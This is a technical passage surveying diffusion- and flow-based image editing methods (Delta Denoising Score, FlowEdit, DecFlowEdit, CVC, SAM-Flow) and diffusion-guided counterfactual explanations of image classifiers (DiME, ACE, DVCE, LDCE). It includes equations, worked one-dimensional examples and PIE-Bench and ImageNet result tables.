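The optimiser moves against this gradient, so the term $s\,\Delta\epsilon$ makes the picture fit the prompt better. The residual in front of it does not involve the prompt at all. By the formula for the clean-image estimate, it equals

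$$\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t,\varnothing)-\epsilon=\frac{a_t}{\sigma_t}\big(y-\hat y_0(\varnothing)\big)$$

Moving against the residual pulls the picture towards the model's estimate of it, which is a blurry average at high noise. The residual also changes with each noise sample, so the steps are erratic.

The one-dimensional example shows this pull for the class centred at +1 with variance 0.25. The noise is $\sigma=1$ and the guidance scale is 1, so the gradient is the conditional prediction minus the added noise. A value of 1.5 is an ordinary member of this class, but the model's estimates from its noisy versions average 1.1, and repeated steps move it to 1.0. Even with a perfect model, every member of the class ends at the class average. In photographs, this averaging removes fine detail.

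Hertz, Aberman and Cohen-Or (2023) saw this in *Delta Denoising Score*. When they used score distillation to turn a snowboarding panda into a squirrel, the rest of the picture blurred. The picture blurred even when they kept the original prompt and asked for no change. *Training-Free Multi-Concept Image Editing* (2026) likewise reports unwanted changes across the whole picture.

*Text-to-3D with Classifier Score Distillation* (2023) drops the residual and follows $\Delta\epsilon$ alone, the gradient of the implicit classifier, to generate, texture and edit 3D objects. But the residual does have a use. In the two-class example, the gradient of $\log p(+1\mid x)$ shrinks but never reaches zero, so without the residual to pull it back, a picture that follows this gradient keeps drifting past the typical members of its class.

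*Noise-Free Score Distillation* (2023) is designed to keep that useful part. Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) summarise the method in *ACEdit* as splitting the conditional noise prediction into alignment with the condition, a correction towards the kind of image the model was trained to produce, and denoising. Alignment corresponds to $\Delta\epsilon$. The denoising part only reflects the noise that the program has just added, so the method removes it and keeps the correction. Separating the two is difficult because the unconditional prediction combines them.

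Variational score distillation fine-tunes a second network on the pictures being optimised, and subtracts that network's prediction, instead of the sampled noise, from the original network's prediction. Both networks receive the same noisy picture, so most of the denoising part of their predictions cancels.

### Subtracting the source image's own gradient

An editor has something that a generator lacks, namely a real photograph and a description of it. Hertz and colleagues use these to estimate the unwanted part of the gradient. They add the same noise to the photograph $x$ and the edited picture $y$, predict each under its own prompt, and subtract:

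$$\nabla_y L=w(t)\,\big[\tilde\epsilon(y_t,t,\text{target})-\tilde\epsilon(x_t,t,\text{source})\big]$$

The edited picture starts as a copy of the photograph. Its update is the score-distillation gradient for the edit minus the one for the photograph. Both gradients subtract the same sampled noise, so the noise cancels and leaves the difference between the model's two noise predictions. Any blurring effect the gradients share also cancels.

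Suppose the photograph is the number −1.3, from the class centred at −1, and the target is the class centred at +1. With $\sigma=1$ and no guidance, the bracket equals $(y-x-2)/1.25$ for every noise draw, so it reaches zero at $y=0.7$. Like the source, the result is 0.3 below the average of its class. Plain score distillation would have ended at exactly 1 and lost this individual trait.

The example also shows why the method can stop. If both predictions used the same noisy picture, their difference would have a constant size of 1.6, as in the two-prompt likelihood ratio. Here the predictions use different pictures, and the growing gap between the pictures balances the difference between the prompts. The balance is exact only because the two classes have equal variance.

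The subtraction relies on the photograph and the edited picture having similar average gradients when each is paired with its matching prompt. Hertz and colleagues justify it by arguing that this average should ideally be near zero, so that anything left over is an error. That is not quite right, because in the example even a perfect model gives an average gradient of 0.4 for a value of 1.5 under its correct label.

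They tested both points. On 100 generated pictures with their captions, the gradient was far from zero, though smaller than when the captions were shuffled. But they averaged the gradient's length over noise draws, and random variation alone would make that average positive. In their other, more relevant test, they used 10,000 pairs of similar pictures, each picture with its own caption, and the two gradients pointed in strongly correlated directions.

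Hertz and colleagues tested the edits on 1,000 generated pictures and prompts from the InstructPix2Pix dataset. On average, their method stayed closer to the source and matched the prompt better than SDEdit and Plug-and-Play. A large guidance scale hardly improved the match and preserved much less of the source. They acknowledge that results on real photographs were worse. Each edit took about 20 seconds.

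They then trained a network to make such edits in one pass, using the same gradient and a penalty for differing from the input. On 2,000 translations of real cat photographs into other animals, the network's outputs had an LPIPS distance of 0.104 from the originals, compared with more than 0.3 for both Plug-and-Play and InstructPix2Pix. The network was also about 50 times faster.

In early training runs, though, the network put roughly the same lion in the same place in every picture, whatever the cat was doing, and copied the rest. Hertz and colleagues compare this to a network fooling the discriminator that scores its output, and they prevented it by raising the guidance scale gradually. A network trained on this gradient for long enough can thus learn an edit that doesn't depend on the photograph's content.

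Subtraction preserves only what the model treats alike in both pictures, so it cannot repair failures that come from how the model interprets the prompt. For example, a request for orange curtains also turned the pillows orange, and replacing a dog's reflection with a shadow changed the lighting, the weather and parts of the background. *Posterior Distillation Sampling* (2023) adds that nothing in the formula explicitly preserves the source's identity, so results can still differ greatly from the source.

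### FlowEdit

Flow models allow a similar edit without optimisation. Dividing a flow model's noise estimate by $-t$ gives the score:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)=-\frac{x_t+(1-t)\,v}{t}$$

Subtracting one score from another cancels $x_t$ only if both velocities come from the same noisy image. Otherwise, a term remains that depends on the difference between the two images.

FlowEdit, which Kulikov, Kleiner and colleagues published in 2025, uses two different pictures. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DecFlowEdit*, set out its procedure:

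1. Set the edited picture $y$ equal to the photograph $x$, and start at a fairly high noise level $t$.
2. Draw fresh noise and make a noisy source, $x_t=(1-t)x+t\epsilon$.
3. Add the change made so far to the noisy source, $y_t=x_t+(y-x)$.
4. Predict the velocity of $x_t$ under the source prompt and of $y_t$ under the target prompt, each with its own guidance scale.
5. Subtract the source velocity from the target velocity to get $\Delta v$.
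6. Move to the next lower noise level $t'$, replace $y$ with $y+(t'-t)\,\Delta v$, and return to step 2.

The procedure does not use inversion, so it carries no inversion errors into the edit. It also stops by itself when the noise level reaches zero.

In the one-dimensional example without guidance, a full run from $t=1$ moves −1.3 to 0.7, the same result as Delta Denoising Score. Starting at $t=0.7$ moves it only to 0.28. Skipping the noisiest levels therefore keeps the edit closer to the source. FlowEdit's default settings skip the first 17 of 50 steps on Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and the first 4 of 28 on FLUX.1-dev.

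Zhan and colleagues found that FlowEdit left photographs almost unchanged when both guidance scales were set to 1. One likely reason is that a partly noised photograph of a goat still looks like a goat, so the word "horse" barely changes the model's estimate. FlowEdit therefore relies on strong guidance, with default scales of 3.5 for the source and 13.5 for the target on SD3, and 1.5 and 5.5 on FLUX.1-dev.

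### What unequal guidance scales do to the background

Zhan and colleagues found that these unequal scales cause much of FlowEdit's damage to backgrounds. Let $d$ be the conditional velocity minus the unconditional one, with a subscript for the source or target branch. At any given step, the guided velocity difference is then

$$\Delta v=\Delta v_{1,1}+(s_{\text{tar}}-s_{\text{src}})\,d_{\text{src}}+(s_{\text{tar}}-1)(d_{\text{tar}}-d_{\text{src}})$$

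where $\Delta v_{1,1}$ is the difference with both scales at 1.

In one of their examples, a goat stands next to a cat, and the edit turns the goat into a horse. Both prompts mention the cat, so $d_{\text{tar}}$ and $d_{\text{src}}$ are nearly the same on the cat, and the last term almost vanishes. But on SD3 the middle term still leaves $13.5-3.5=10$ times $d_{\text{src}}$. This is ordinary guidance towards "cat" at strength 10, even though the edit should leave the cat unchanged. In their test on FLUX.1-dev, the default scales did change the cat.

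To measure the leak, they used PIE-Bench, Ju and colleagues' benchmark with hand-marked edit regions. They divided the average size of the velocity difference outside the marked region by its average size inside, so a ratio of 1 would mean the difference was equally large in both. Changing the scales from 1 to their defaults raised the ratio from 0.52 to 0.80 on FLUX.1-dev, from 0.60 to 0.83 on SD3 and from 0.59 to 0.84 on SD3.5.

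When the terms were measured separately on SD3 with the default scales, the middle term averaged 3.65 inside the region and 2.33 outside, about three times the unguided difference at the same points. The damage also compounds, because once guidance has altered the background, the two noisy pictures differ there, and even the unguided part of the difference becomes less local.

Setting the two scales equal removes the middle term, but the last term still amplifies small differences outside the region. As the common scale increased, edits matched the prompt better, but the signal became less local.

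Enlarging the unguided difference does not work either. Zhan and colleagues scaled it up at each step to the same overall size as the guided difference, but the results were badly blurred and matched the prompt less well than those from default FlowEdit. Guidance must therefore change the direction of the edit as well as its size.

The DecFlowEdit method runs FlowEdit twice. The first run sets both scales to 1 and only finds the region to edit. It adds up the velocity differences over the middle half of the schedule, takes the size of the sum at each position, and smooths and rescales the result into a soft map with values between 0 and 1. The second run starts again from the photograph with the default scales and multiplies each update by the map.

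Unlike DiffEdit, which averages absolute values, DecFlowEdit adds the difference vectors first, so random disagreements can cancel. On FLUX.1-dev, the unguided differences at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 inside the edit region and 0.41 outside, so adding them favours the region. DecFlowEdit's maps overlapped the hand-marked regions by 0.42 out of 1, compared with 0.34 for a DiffEdit mask on the same model. Zhan and colleagues had lowered DiffEdit's threshold to 0.15 because the default of 0.5 barely worked on this model.

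A separate segmentation system found the regions even more accurately, with an overlap of 0.55. But its final edits preserved the background only about as well as DecFlowEdit's, which matched the prompt slightly better. For a request to make a bicycle rusty, DecFlowEdit's map covered the metal parts instead of the whole bicycle.

The map has familiar weaknesses. When the edit adds an object, the map spreads out or highlights something related that is already in the picture. When the edit changes the style of the whole picture, the map covers it unevenly, and Zhan and colleagues recommend plain FlowEdit. The extra run doubles the computation on FLUX.1-dev, but a shortened first run adds only a quarter and works nearly as well.

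### Subtracting two prompts on the same noisy picture

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *On Exact Editing of Flow-Based Diffusion Models*, had already attributed the error to FlowEdit's unequal scales, but they located it in the unconditional predictions, which do not cancel. Considering only this leftover overstates the error, because the conditional predictions leave an opposite one. Where both prompts agree, the two leftovers combine into the middle term above.

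If the source and target prompts are identical, the photograph should come back unchanged, but Li and colleagues found that FlowEdit drifted steadily away from it. If both branches used the same guidance scale, they would be identical from the first step and the photograph would not change.

Their method, Conditioned Velocity Correction (CVC), drops the unconditional prediction and uses three conditional ones:

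$$\Delta v=\alpha\,\big[v(y_t,\text{source})-v(x_t,\text{source})\big]+\beta\,\big[v(y_t,\text{target})-v(y_t,\text{source})\big]$$

The $\beta$ bracket compares the two prompts on the same noisy picture, so content that both describe tends to cancel at any strength. The $\alpha$ bracket keeps the prompt fixed and measures how the velocity responds to the change made so far. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the formula reduces to FlowEdit without guidance. Li and colleagues use $\alpha=1$ throughout, with $\beta=7$ on SD3 and $\beta=3.5$ on FLUX.1-dev.

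These strengths are empirical, because the formula doesn't determine how large $\beta$ should be. In the one-dimensional example, $\beta=7$ would move the number by 14 instead of 2, but trained models need a large value because their difference between the prompts is too weak.

CVC also corrects each step, which Li and colleagues say keeps the result close to the photograph. The correction's objective, as printed, is hard to interpret because it compares the displacement made in one step with the whole source image. Most of the gain comes from the three velocities. On SD3, they cut LPIPS outside the edit region from 0.104 to 0.030, and the correction cut it further to 0.023.

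The table shows the PIE-Bench results of both methods. FlowEdit on SD3 has nearly the same scores in both papers, so a rough comparison of the methods is fair.

| Model | Method | Reported by | LPIPS outside the region (lower is better) | CLIP similarity, whole picture (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | FlowEdit, both scales 1 | Zhan and colleagues | 0.010 | 23.49 |
| SD3 | FlowEdit | Zhan and colleagues | 0.100 | 27.51 |
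| SD3 | DecFlowEdit | Zhan and colleagues | 0.031 | 26.71 |
| SD3 | FlowEdit | Li and colleagues | 0.104 | 27.51 |
| SD3 | CVC | Li and colleagues | 0.023 | 25.64 |
| FLUX.1-dev | FlowEdit, both scales 1 | Zhan and colleagues | 0.008 | 23.47 |
| FLUX.1-dev | FlowEdit | Zhan and colleagues | 0.105 | 25.88 |
| FLUX.1-dev | DecFlowEdit | Zhan and colleagues | 0.021 | 25.25 |
| FLUX.1-dev | FlowEdit | Li and colleagues | 0.112 | 25.25 |
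| FLUX.1-dev | CVC | Li and colleagues | 0.016 | 24.50 |

The pictures in the rows with both scales at 1 hardly changed, so those rows serve as a floor. On SD3, FlowEdit raises CLIP similarity by about 4.0 points above that floor. DecFlowEdit achieves about 80% of this rise and CVC about 53%. Equal gains in CLIP similarity do not necessarily mean equal amounts of editing, but the gap suggests that CVC preserves the source image so well partly because it edits less.

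Some loss is also unavoidable, even with a perfect mask. When Zhan and colleagues confined FlowEdit to the hand-marked regions on FLUX.1-dev, CLIP similarity inside the region fell from 22.71 to 22.41, roughly half the drop seen with DecFlowEdit, which scored 22.15. FlowEdit probably gains some of its score by changing things around the object, outside the marked region.

### Taking the location from attention

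*SAM-Flow* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the velocity difference only to determine what changes, and takes the location from attention maps. It first makes a rough edit, called the scout image, with plain FlowEdit. It then computes attention maps for the edited words in both the photograph and the scout image, and combines the regions they highlight.

The scout image shows where a new object would go and how far a larger replacement would extend, which masks made from the photograph alone cannot show. If the user wants a new background, the method can instead protect the main subject's region. But someone has to mark which words matter, and a scout image with the object in the wrong place would produce a misplaced mask.

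During the edit, SAM-Flow averages the velocity difference over eight noise draws and takes a FlowEdit step. After every step, it pulls the latent outside the mask back to the source, with a soft border around the mask. Once a position enters the mask, it stays there. When Cui and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time, removing this permanence had the largest effect.

They tested it on an extended version of the benchmark used for FlowEdit, where CLIP similarity is on a scale up to 1:

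| Model | Method | CLIP similarity | Background SSIM | Background LPIPS | Overall user rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | FlowEdit | 0.342 | 0.844 | 0.082 | 7.6 |
| SD3 | SAM-Flow | 0.344 | 0.925 | 0.031 | 9.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev | FlowEdit | 0.337 | 0.863 | 0.076 | 8.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | SAM-Flow | 0.340 | 0.902 | 0.028 | 9.2 |

The background scores favour SAM-Flow because Cui and colleagues defined the background with SAM-Flow's own final mask, so they measured preservation exactly where their method restores the source. The ratings from 20 people also favour SAM-Flow, but they do not depend on that mask.

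SAM-Flow also used a higher target guidance scale than FlowEdit on FLUX.1-dev (10.5 versus 5.5). This may explain why SAM-Flow, unlike the other two methods, lost no CLIP similarity. A mask that holds the background in place allows stronger guidance inside the masked area.

### Models without a separate unconditional prediction

Guidance requires an extra pass at every step, so developers often train a student network to produce the guided prediction in one pass. FLUX.1-dev is a guidance-distilled model of this kind, which takes the guidance scale as an input and returns a single velocity.

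FlowEdit needs only one prediction per prompt, so it still works on a guidance-distilled model. Distillation also preserves the difference between the two prompts' predictions well. If the student copies its teacher exactly, subtracting the student's outputs for two prompts on the same noisy picture at the same scale cancels the unconditional part and leaves the difference between the teacher's conditional predictions, multiplied by the scale.

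The difference between conditional and unconditional predictions is harder to get. Because the guidance formula is linear in the scale, subtracting the student's output at a scale of 1 from its output at 2 should recover it. This works only if the student learned the linear relation accurately, and even a small error matters because the difference itself is small. It is also uncertain whether the three-term formula holds on FLUX.1-dev, since Zhan and colleagues measured its terms separately only on SD3.

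An ordinary model's velocity converts into a score because its clean estimate is an average over possible pictures. A student that also needs fewer steps, such as four, has to produce a sharp picture where an ordinary model would give a blurry average. Its velocity no longer converts reliably into a score, so the difference between two of its outputs need not approximate the gradient of any log-probability.

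Dorfman and colleagues work around this by using the undistilled model as a teacher. Their editor, FLUX.2-klein, runs in four steps without guidance, and it gradually loses texture and shifts colours over many consecutive edits. They retrain it on its own chains of ten edits. The teacher receives the original photograph and all the instructions so far, and uses a guidance scale of 2. Its unconditional prediction omits the instructions but keeps the photograph.

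The training signal is again a difference of velocities, the teacher's guided prediction minus the prediction of an auxiliary network that learns to imitate the student's output. Because both networks receive the same photograph and instructions, much of the signal reflects how the student's pictures differ from the teacher's. Training took about 4.4 hours on one GPU, and the retrained editor still uses four steps without guidance.

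Noroozi, Gil Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance Free Image Editing via Explicit Conditioning*, remove guidance by changing the noise. InstructPix2Pix normally needs three predictions per step, which it combines with one scale for the photograph $I$ and another for the instruction $P$:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing)+s_I\big[\epsilon(I,\varnothing)-\epsilon(\varnothing,\varnothing)\big]+s_P\big[\epsilon(I,P)-\epsilon(I,\varnothing)\big]$$

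The last bracketed term is the difference that Mirzaei and colleagues use to make their relevance map. Explicit Conditioning instead starts from Gaussian noise whose mean and variance encode both the photograph and the instruction. The network learns to turn this noise into the edited picture and runs only once per step.

Noroozi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested their method on the InstructPix2Pix test set, using ten steps for every method. They measured how closely the direction of each picture's change matched that of its caption's change in CLIP's feature space. Their method scored 0.191, compared with 0.177 for InstructPix2Pix with three passes and 0.114 with one. They also used their own measure, which compares each picture's change with the change in the dataset's edited picture. The scores on it were 0.576, 0.448 and 0.390, in the same order.

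Users can no longer adjust the guidance scales. Noroozi and colleagues acknowledge that users can now control how closely the result follows the photograph only by rewording the instruction. In the version where the instruction reaches the network only through the starting noise, the prediction difference also disappears. There is no prompt to leave empty, and changing the instruction changes the starting noise, so the two predictions would no longer be for the same noisy picture.

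## Filtering a classifier's gradients to remove adversarial changes

Researchers also use the prediction difference to check candidate changes from another network when explaining an image classifier's decisions. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a young bald eagle "kite". A counterfactual explanation is the smallest meaningful change to the photograph that makes the classifier label it "bald eagle". If the change turns the bird's head white, the classifier probably relies on white heads and misclassifies eagles too young to have them.

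The usual definition has two terms. For a photograph $x$, a target classifier $f$ (the one to explain) and a wanted answer $y$, the explanation is the image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda_c\,L(f(x'),y)+\lambda_d\,d(x',x)$$

The loss $L$ falls as the classifier becomes more confident in $y$, the distance $d$ keeps $x'$ close to the photograph, and the two weights set how much each term counts.

Neither term measures whether a change is meaningful, and following the gradient of this formula usually gives an adversarial change. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. Suppose the log odds of "bald eagle" change by an average of 0.01 per unit change in each number, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Moving every number by 0.005 in whichever direction favours "bald eagle" is invisible, but together these changes raise the log odds by 9.8, which multiplies the odds by about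 18,000. A white head requires large changes to many pixels, so the optimiser is unlikely to produce one.

The gradients of adversarially robust classifiers, which are trained to resist such changes, tend to point towards visible features. But Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) point out in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* that these classifiers are less accurate. Someone who wants to explain an ordinary classifier also can't replace it with a robust one.

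### Diffusion models as a safeguard

A diffusion model can also keep changes meaningful. As in SDEdit, the program adds noise to the photograph and then denoises it, but here the target classifier's gradient steers each step. The noise hides fine pixel patterns, and the diffusion model tends not to restore those that real pictures don't contain.

An ordinary classifier gives poor gradients on noisy images, so it needs a clean version of the image at every step. DiME, the method in Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie's *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), produces one by running all the remaining denoising steps each time. It starts 60 steps from the end, so a single explanation takes about 1,800 denoising steps. Sending the gradient back through all the remaining steps would use too much memory, so DiME divides the gradient at the clean image by $a_t$ and applies the result to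 the noisy one. On small photographs of faces, its changes to smiles had an FID of 3.17, compared with 29.4 for DiVE, an earlier method.

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) presents a second method, ACE, which runs an ordinary adversarial attack but puts a diffusion model in front of the classifier. Each attack step adds a little noise to the image, removes it in about five denoising steps, and then computes the classifier's loss. The denoising removes fine adversarial patterns, so the attack has to find changes that survive it. ACE then marks the places that changed most, and an inpainting step restores the original everywhere else.

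Augustin and colleagues' method, DVCE, uses a clean version that takes less compute, the one-step estimate $\hat{x}_0$. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of this estimate on 300 ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt, a modern classifier, gave the requested answer for 95% of the resulting images when the method used the estimate, compared with only 37% when the classifier received the noisy images directly.

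But a clean estimate doesn't make the gradient meaningful. Augustin and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier's gradient still produced only tiny changes, much like adversarial ones. *DocVCE* (2025), which explains classifiers of document images, reports the same problem with direct guidance.

### DVCE's second classifier

DVCE adds an adversarially robust classifier trained on similar images. Let $\hat v$ be the target classifier's gradient scaled to length 1, and let $\hat w$ be the part of the robust classifier's gradient at right angles to it, also scaled to length 1. If the two gradients are more than 30° apart, DVCE moves the image in the direction

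$$\cos(30^\circ)\,\hat v+\sin(30^\circ)\,\hat w$$

The method uses the robust gradient unchanged if it is within 30° of the target classifier's gradient. The result always lies within that angle, so a small step still raises the target classifier's confidence.

Väth and colleagues tested how much this projection contributes by checking whether other networks also assigned the finished images to the requested class. An adversarial change that alters one network's prediction often doesn't alter another's. With the projection, ConvNeXt assigned 95% of the images to the requested class, and the other trained networks did so for between 28% and 54%. Without it, ConvNeXt still did so for 83%, but the others did for only 1% to 20%. Most of the successes without the projection were therefore adversarial, and so were many of those with it.

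Farid and colleagues object that the second, robust classifier shapes the images, so a viewer can't tell which features come from the target classifier. They measured the angle between the two classifiers' gradients while making 100 explanations, and 97.73% of the pairs were more than 60° apart. DVCE therefore almost always has to mix the two gradients. They also show images that look nearly the same when DVCE uses the robust classifier alone.

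The angles are weaker evidence than the images. Two random directions in 196,608 dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, and even two gradients with a cosine similarity of 0.3, which would be substantial agreement, are 73° apart. The mixed direction stays within 30° of the target gradient whatever the original angle, and the target gradient supplies at least 75% of the mixed direction's squared length in these cases. But if the target gradient's share is largely invisible noise, the remaining 25% could still produce most of what a person sees.

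Augustin and colleagues' tests fit that explanation. The images often showed no features of the new class when the allowed angle was 15° or less, but always showed some at 30° or more. The robust classifier's share of the squared length is 7% at 15° and 25% at 30°. They chose 30° to stay as close as possible to the target classifier.

Väth and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for the objection. They used an untrained network with random weights as the target classifier, so its gradients contained no information about any class. DVCE still moved 14% to 23% of the images into the requested class, as judged by five trained networks. Without the projection, the figure was between 0% and 4%. The features must have come from the robust classifier. Väth and colleagues suggest discarding any image that the target classifier itself doesn't assign to the requested class. This would remove all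 the images made for the random network, but it wouldn't show where the features in the remaining images came from.

Augustin and colleagues tried DVCE with three robust classifiers and found that switching between them changed the results about as little as drawing new noise. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular robust classifier. But all three learned from the same dataset in a similar way and could add the same features, so the test doesn't rule out the objection.

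### Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations

Farid and colleagues replace the robust classifier with the diffusion model's prediction difference. Their method, LDCE, keeps the target classifier's gradient only where it points in roughly the same direction as $\Delta\epsilon$, which they call consensus guidance. LDCE needs no second classifier, and when used with Stable Diffusion, it also needs no generative model trained on the target classifier's data.

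The preprint gives the algorithm in full:

1. Encode the photograph as a latent and add noise. For ImageNet, the starting level is 191 out of 500.
2. Predict the noise twice, once with the empty condition and once with the wanted class. The text version uses a prompt such as "a photo of a bald eagle".
3. Use the unconditional prediction to estimate the clean latent, and decode it into a picture $\hat{x}_0$.
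4. Show this picture to the target classifier and compute $g=\sigma_t\nabla_{z_t}L(f(\hat{x}_0),c)$, the scaled gradient of its loss with respect to the noisy latent $z_t$.
5. At each position of the latent grid, measure the angle between $g$ and $\Delta\epsilon$.
6. Set $g$ to zero wherever the angle exceeds a threshold $\gamma$, usually between 45° and 55°. Call the result $\tilde g$.
7. Compute $h=\sigma_t\nabla_{z_t}d(\hat{x}_0,x)$, the scaled gradient of the distance from the original photograph.
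8. Combine the terms into a new noise prediction, take one DDIM step with it, and return to step 2 until no noise is left. Then decode the latent.

The combined prediction in the last step is

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+\eta\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|\left(\lambda_c\frac{\tilde g}{\|\tilde g\|}+\lambda_d\frac{h}{\|h\|}\right)$$

with $\eta=2$. On ImageNet, the text version uses $\lambda_c=3.95$ and $\lambda_d=1.2$.

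LDCE uses the prediction difference $\Delta\epsilon$ only to decide which parts of $g$ to keep, and does not add it to this sum. Ordinary guidance would add a multiple of $\Delta\epsilon$, which would push the image towards the diffusion model's representation of the class, regardless of which features the target classifier relied on.

The term $g$ has the same minus sign as $\Delta\epsilon$ as long as $L$ is a loss, such as $-\log p_f(c\mid\hat{x}_0)$. Adding $g$ to the predicted noise then lowers the loss, just as adding $\Delta\epsilon$ in ordinary guidance makes the image fit the condition better. The distance term works the same way.

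The published version puts an extra minus sign in front of the classifier's gradient. This is correct only if $L$ is a log-probability, but the paper minimises $L$ elsewhere. With an ordinary loss, the printed formula would turn an angle of 30° into 150°, and the filter would keep the gradients it should remove.

### One position in numbers

Stable Diffusion's latent has four numbers at each position. Suppose that at one position the prediction difference is (0.04, −0.02, 0.01, 0.02), which has length 0.05, and the classifier's gradient is (0.002, 0.001, 0.002, 0.002), which has length 0.0036. Their dot product is 0.00012. Dividing it by both lengths gives a cosine of 0.67, or an angle of 48°. The filter would keep this gradient at a threshold of 50° and remove it at 45°.

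The table shows the same calculation for three other gradients too.

| Classifier's gradient at the position | Angle to the prediction difference | Kept at 45° | Kept at 50° | Kept at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.002, −0.001, 0.002, 0.002) | 27° | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (0.002, 0.001, 0.002, 0.002) | 48° | No | Yes | Yes |
| (0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.002) | 71° | No | No | Yes |
| (−0.002, 0.001, 0.001, 0.000) | 137° | No | No | No |

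The gradient in the third row has an angle below 90°, so it would raise the class's probability under both classifiers. The usual thresholds still remove it because they require a fairly close match in direction.

The consensus filter uses only the direction of $\Delta\epsilon$. If all four of its numbers were a hundred times smaller, the angles would be the same. In a patch of sky where the two noise predictions differ only through network error, $\Delta\epsilon$ therefore affects the local gradient as much as it does at the bird's head. Unlike an edit mask such as DiffEdit's, the filter doesn't ignore these weak differences.

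Some gradients also pass the filter by chance. A random direction lies within $\gamma$ of a given vector with probability $(1-\cos\gamma)/2$ in three dimensions and $(\gamma-\sin\gamma\cos\gamma)/\pi$ in four, with $\gamma$ in radians. The first formula applies to the class-conditional version of LDCE, whose model has three numbers per position on a 64 by 64 grid. The second applies to the text version, which has four numbers per position on a 32 by 32 grid.

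| Version and images | Numbers per position | Threshold | Random gradients that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional, ImageNet | 3 | 45° | 14.6% |
| Text, flowers and pets | 4 | 45° | 9.1% |
| Text, ImageNet | 4 | 50° | 12.1% |
| Text, faces (preprint and code) | 4 | 55° | 15.6% |
| Text, faces (published version) | 4 | 90° | 50.0% |

A random gradient would thus pass at about 124 of the 1,024 positions in the text version on ImageNet. Farid and colleagues compared single positions, but comparing larger patches could make these chance passes rarer, because random vectors with more entries are less likely to align.

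### What the filter gains and costs on ImageNet

Farid and colleagues tested LDCE on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet-50 as the target classifier. Each new class was closely related to the original, such as a golf ball for a soccer ball. The flip rate is the share of finished images that the target classifier assigns to the requested class. The table also includes sFID, a version of FID that Jeanneret and colleagues introduced for ACE. It compares the explanations with photographs other than their originals, so a method can't score well just by changing very little.

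The preprint has a single row without the filter, with a flip rate of 98.4% and an FID of 21.70, and doesn't name the diffusion model used. The published version identifies it as the class-conditional model and adds an unfiltered row for the text model, with an FID of 38.0. Comparing the preprint's 21.70 with the filtered text version's 21.0 would therefore understate how much the filter improves realism with a text model.

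| Method | Filter | Flip rate (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | sFID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDCE, class-conditional | No | 98.4% | 21.70 | 27.10 |
| LDCE, class-conditional | Yes | 83.1% | 14.03 | 19.25 |
| LDCE, text | No | 98.5% | 38.0 | 44.23 |
| LDCE, text | Yes | 84.4% | 21.0 | 26.50 |
| DVCE | – | 99.6% | 15.1 | 21.14 |

In comparisons using the same diffusion model with and without the filter, the filter lowers FID by 35% for the class-conditional version and by 45% for the text version. sFID drops by similar amounts. The class-conditional version's average distance from the original photographs stayed about the same, so its gain doesn't seem to come from changing them less. For the text version, one distance measure fell and the other rose.

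With either model, the filter lowered the share of images that flipped the classifier's answer by about 15 percentage points. Images that don't flip the answer are useless as explanations. However, some of the lost flips were probably adversarial and not worth keeping. Testing the images on other networks, as Väth and colleagues did, could show how many, but Farid and colleagues measured success only with the target classifier.

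They did check on a few examples whether visible changes caused the flips. They replaced one square region of the finished image at a time with the matching part of the original photograph and recorded how far the classifier's confidence in the new class fell. It fell most when the replaced region contained visible changes. An adversarial pattern spread over the whole picture would probably not give that result.

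It is less clear whether agreement with $\Delta\epsilon$ improved the realism. The filter also concentrates the classifier's gradient on fewer positions, and that alone might help. The comparison only turns the filter on or off, so it can't separate the two effects. Adding a filter that keeps the same number of randomly chosen positions would help separate them.

The new figures also changed the comparison with DVCE. In the preprint, DVCE had an FID of 23.94 and a flip rate of 84.0%, clearly worse than the class-conditional LDCE on realism and about equal on flips. When Farid and colleagues remeasured DVCE, its FID was only about one point higher than LDCE's, and it flipped almost every image. The main remaining arguments for the filter are that it needs no robust classifier and might give more faithful explanations.

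### Comparisons with ACE and on faces

ACE is too slow for 10,000 photographs, so Farid and colleagues compared it with LDCE on three pairs of ImageNet classes. One version of ACE measures distance by the sum of absolute changes (L1), and the other uses the squared changes (L2).

| Pair of classes | Measure | ACE, L1 | ACE, L2 | LDCE, class-conditional | LDCE, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | Flip rate | 47% | 81% | 88% | 81% |
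| Zebra and sorrel horse | sFID | 122.7 | 98.4 | 113.8 | 121.7 |
| Cheetah and cougar | Flip rate | 77% | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Cheetah and cougar | sFID | 100.5 | 102.5 | 91.8 | 110.8 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | Flip rate | 85% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | sFID | 156.7 | 160.4 | 140.0 | 161.5 |

LDCE does better than ACE on flips and on COUT, which measures how quickly the classifier's answer shifts as one copies the most-changed pixels into the photograph. On realism, the text version of LDCE has a worse sFID than the better ACE version in all three pairs, and the class-conditional version has a worse one on zebras. Farid and colleagues describe both versions as consistently better than ACE except on plain FID, but their table doesn't support this for realism.

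The two groups also disagree about how to interpret S³, which measures the similarity between the explanation and the original using another network's features. Jeanneret and colleagues prefer high similarity because an explanation should change little, while Farid and colleagues prefer low similarity because methods that scored low flipped more images. ACE scores between 0.78 and 0.92, and LDCE between 0.59 and 0.78, so each group's interpretation favours its own method. In the example images, ACE often leaves the photograph almost untouched, which makes it hard to see what the classifier responded to, though a larger change than necessary isn't a better explanation either.

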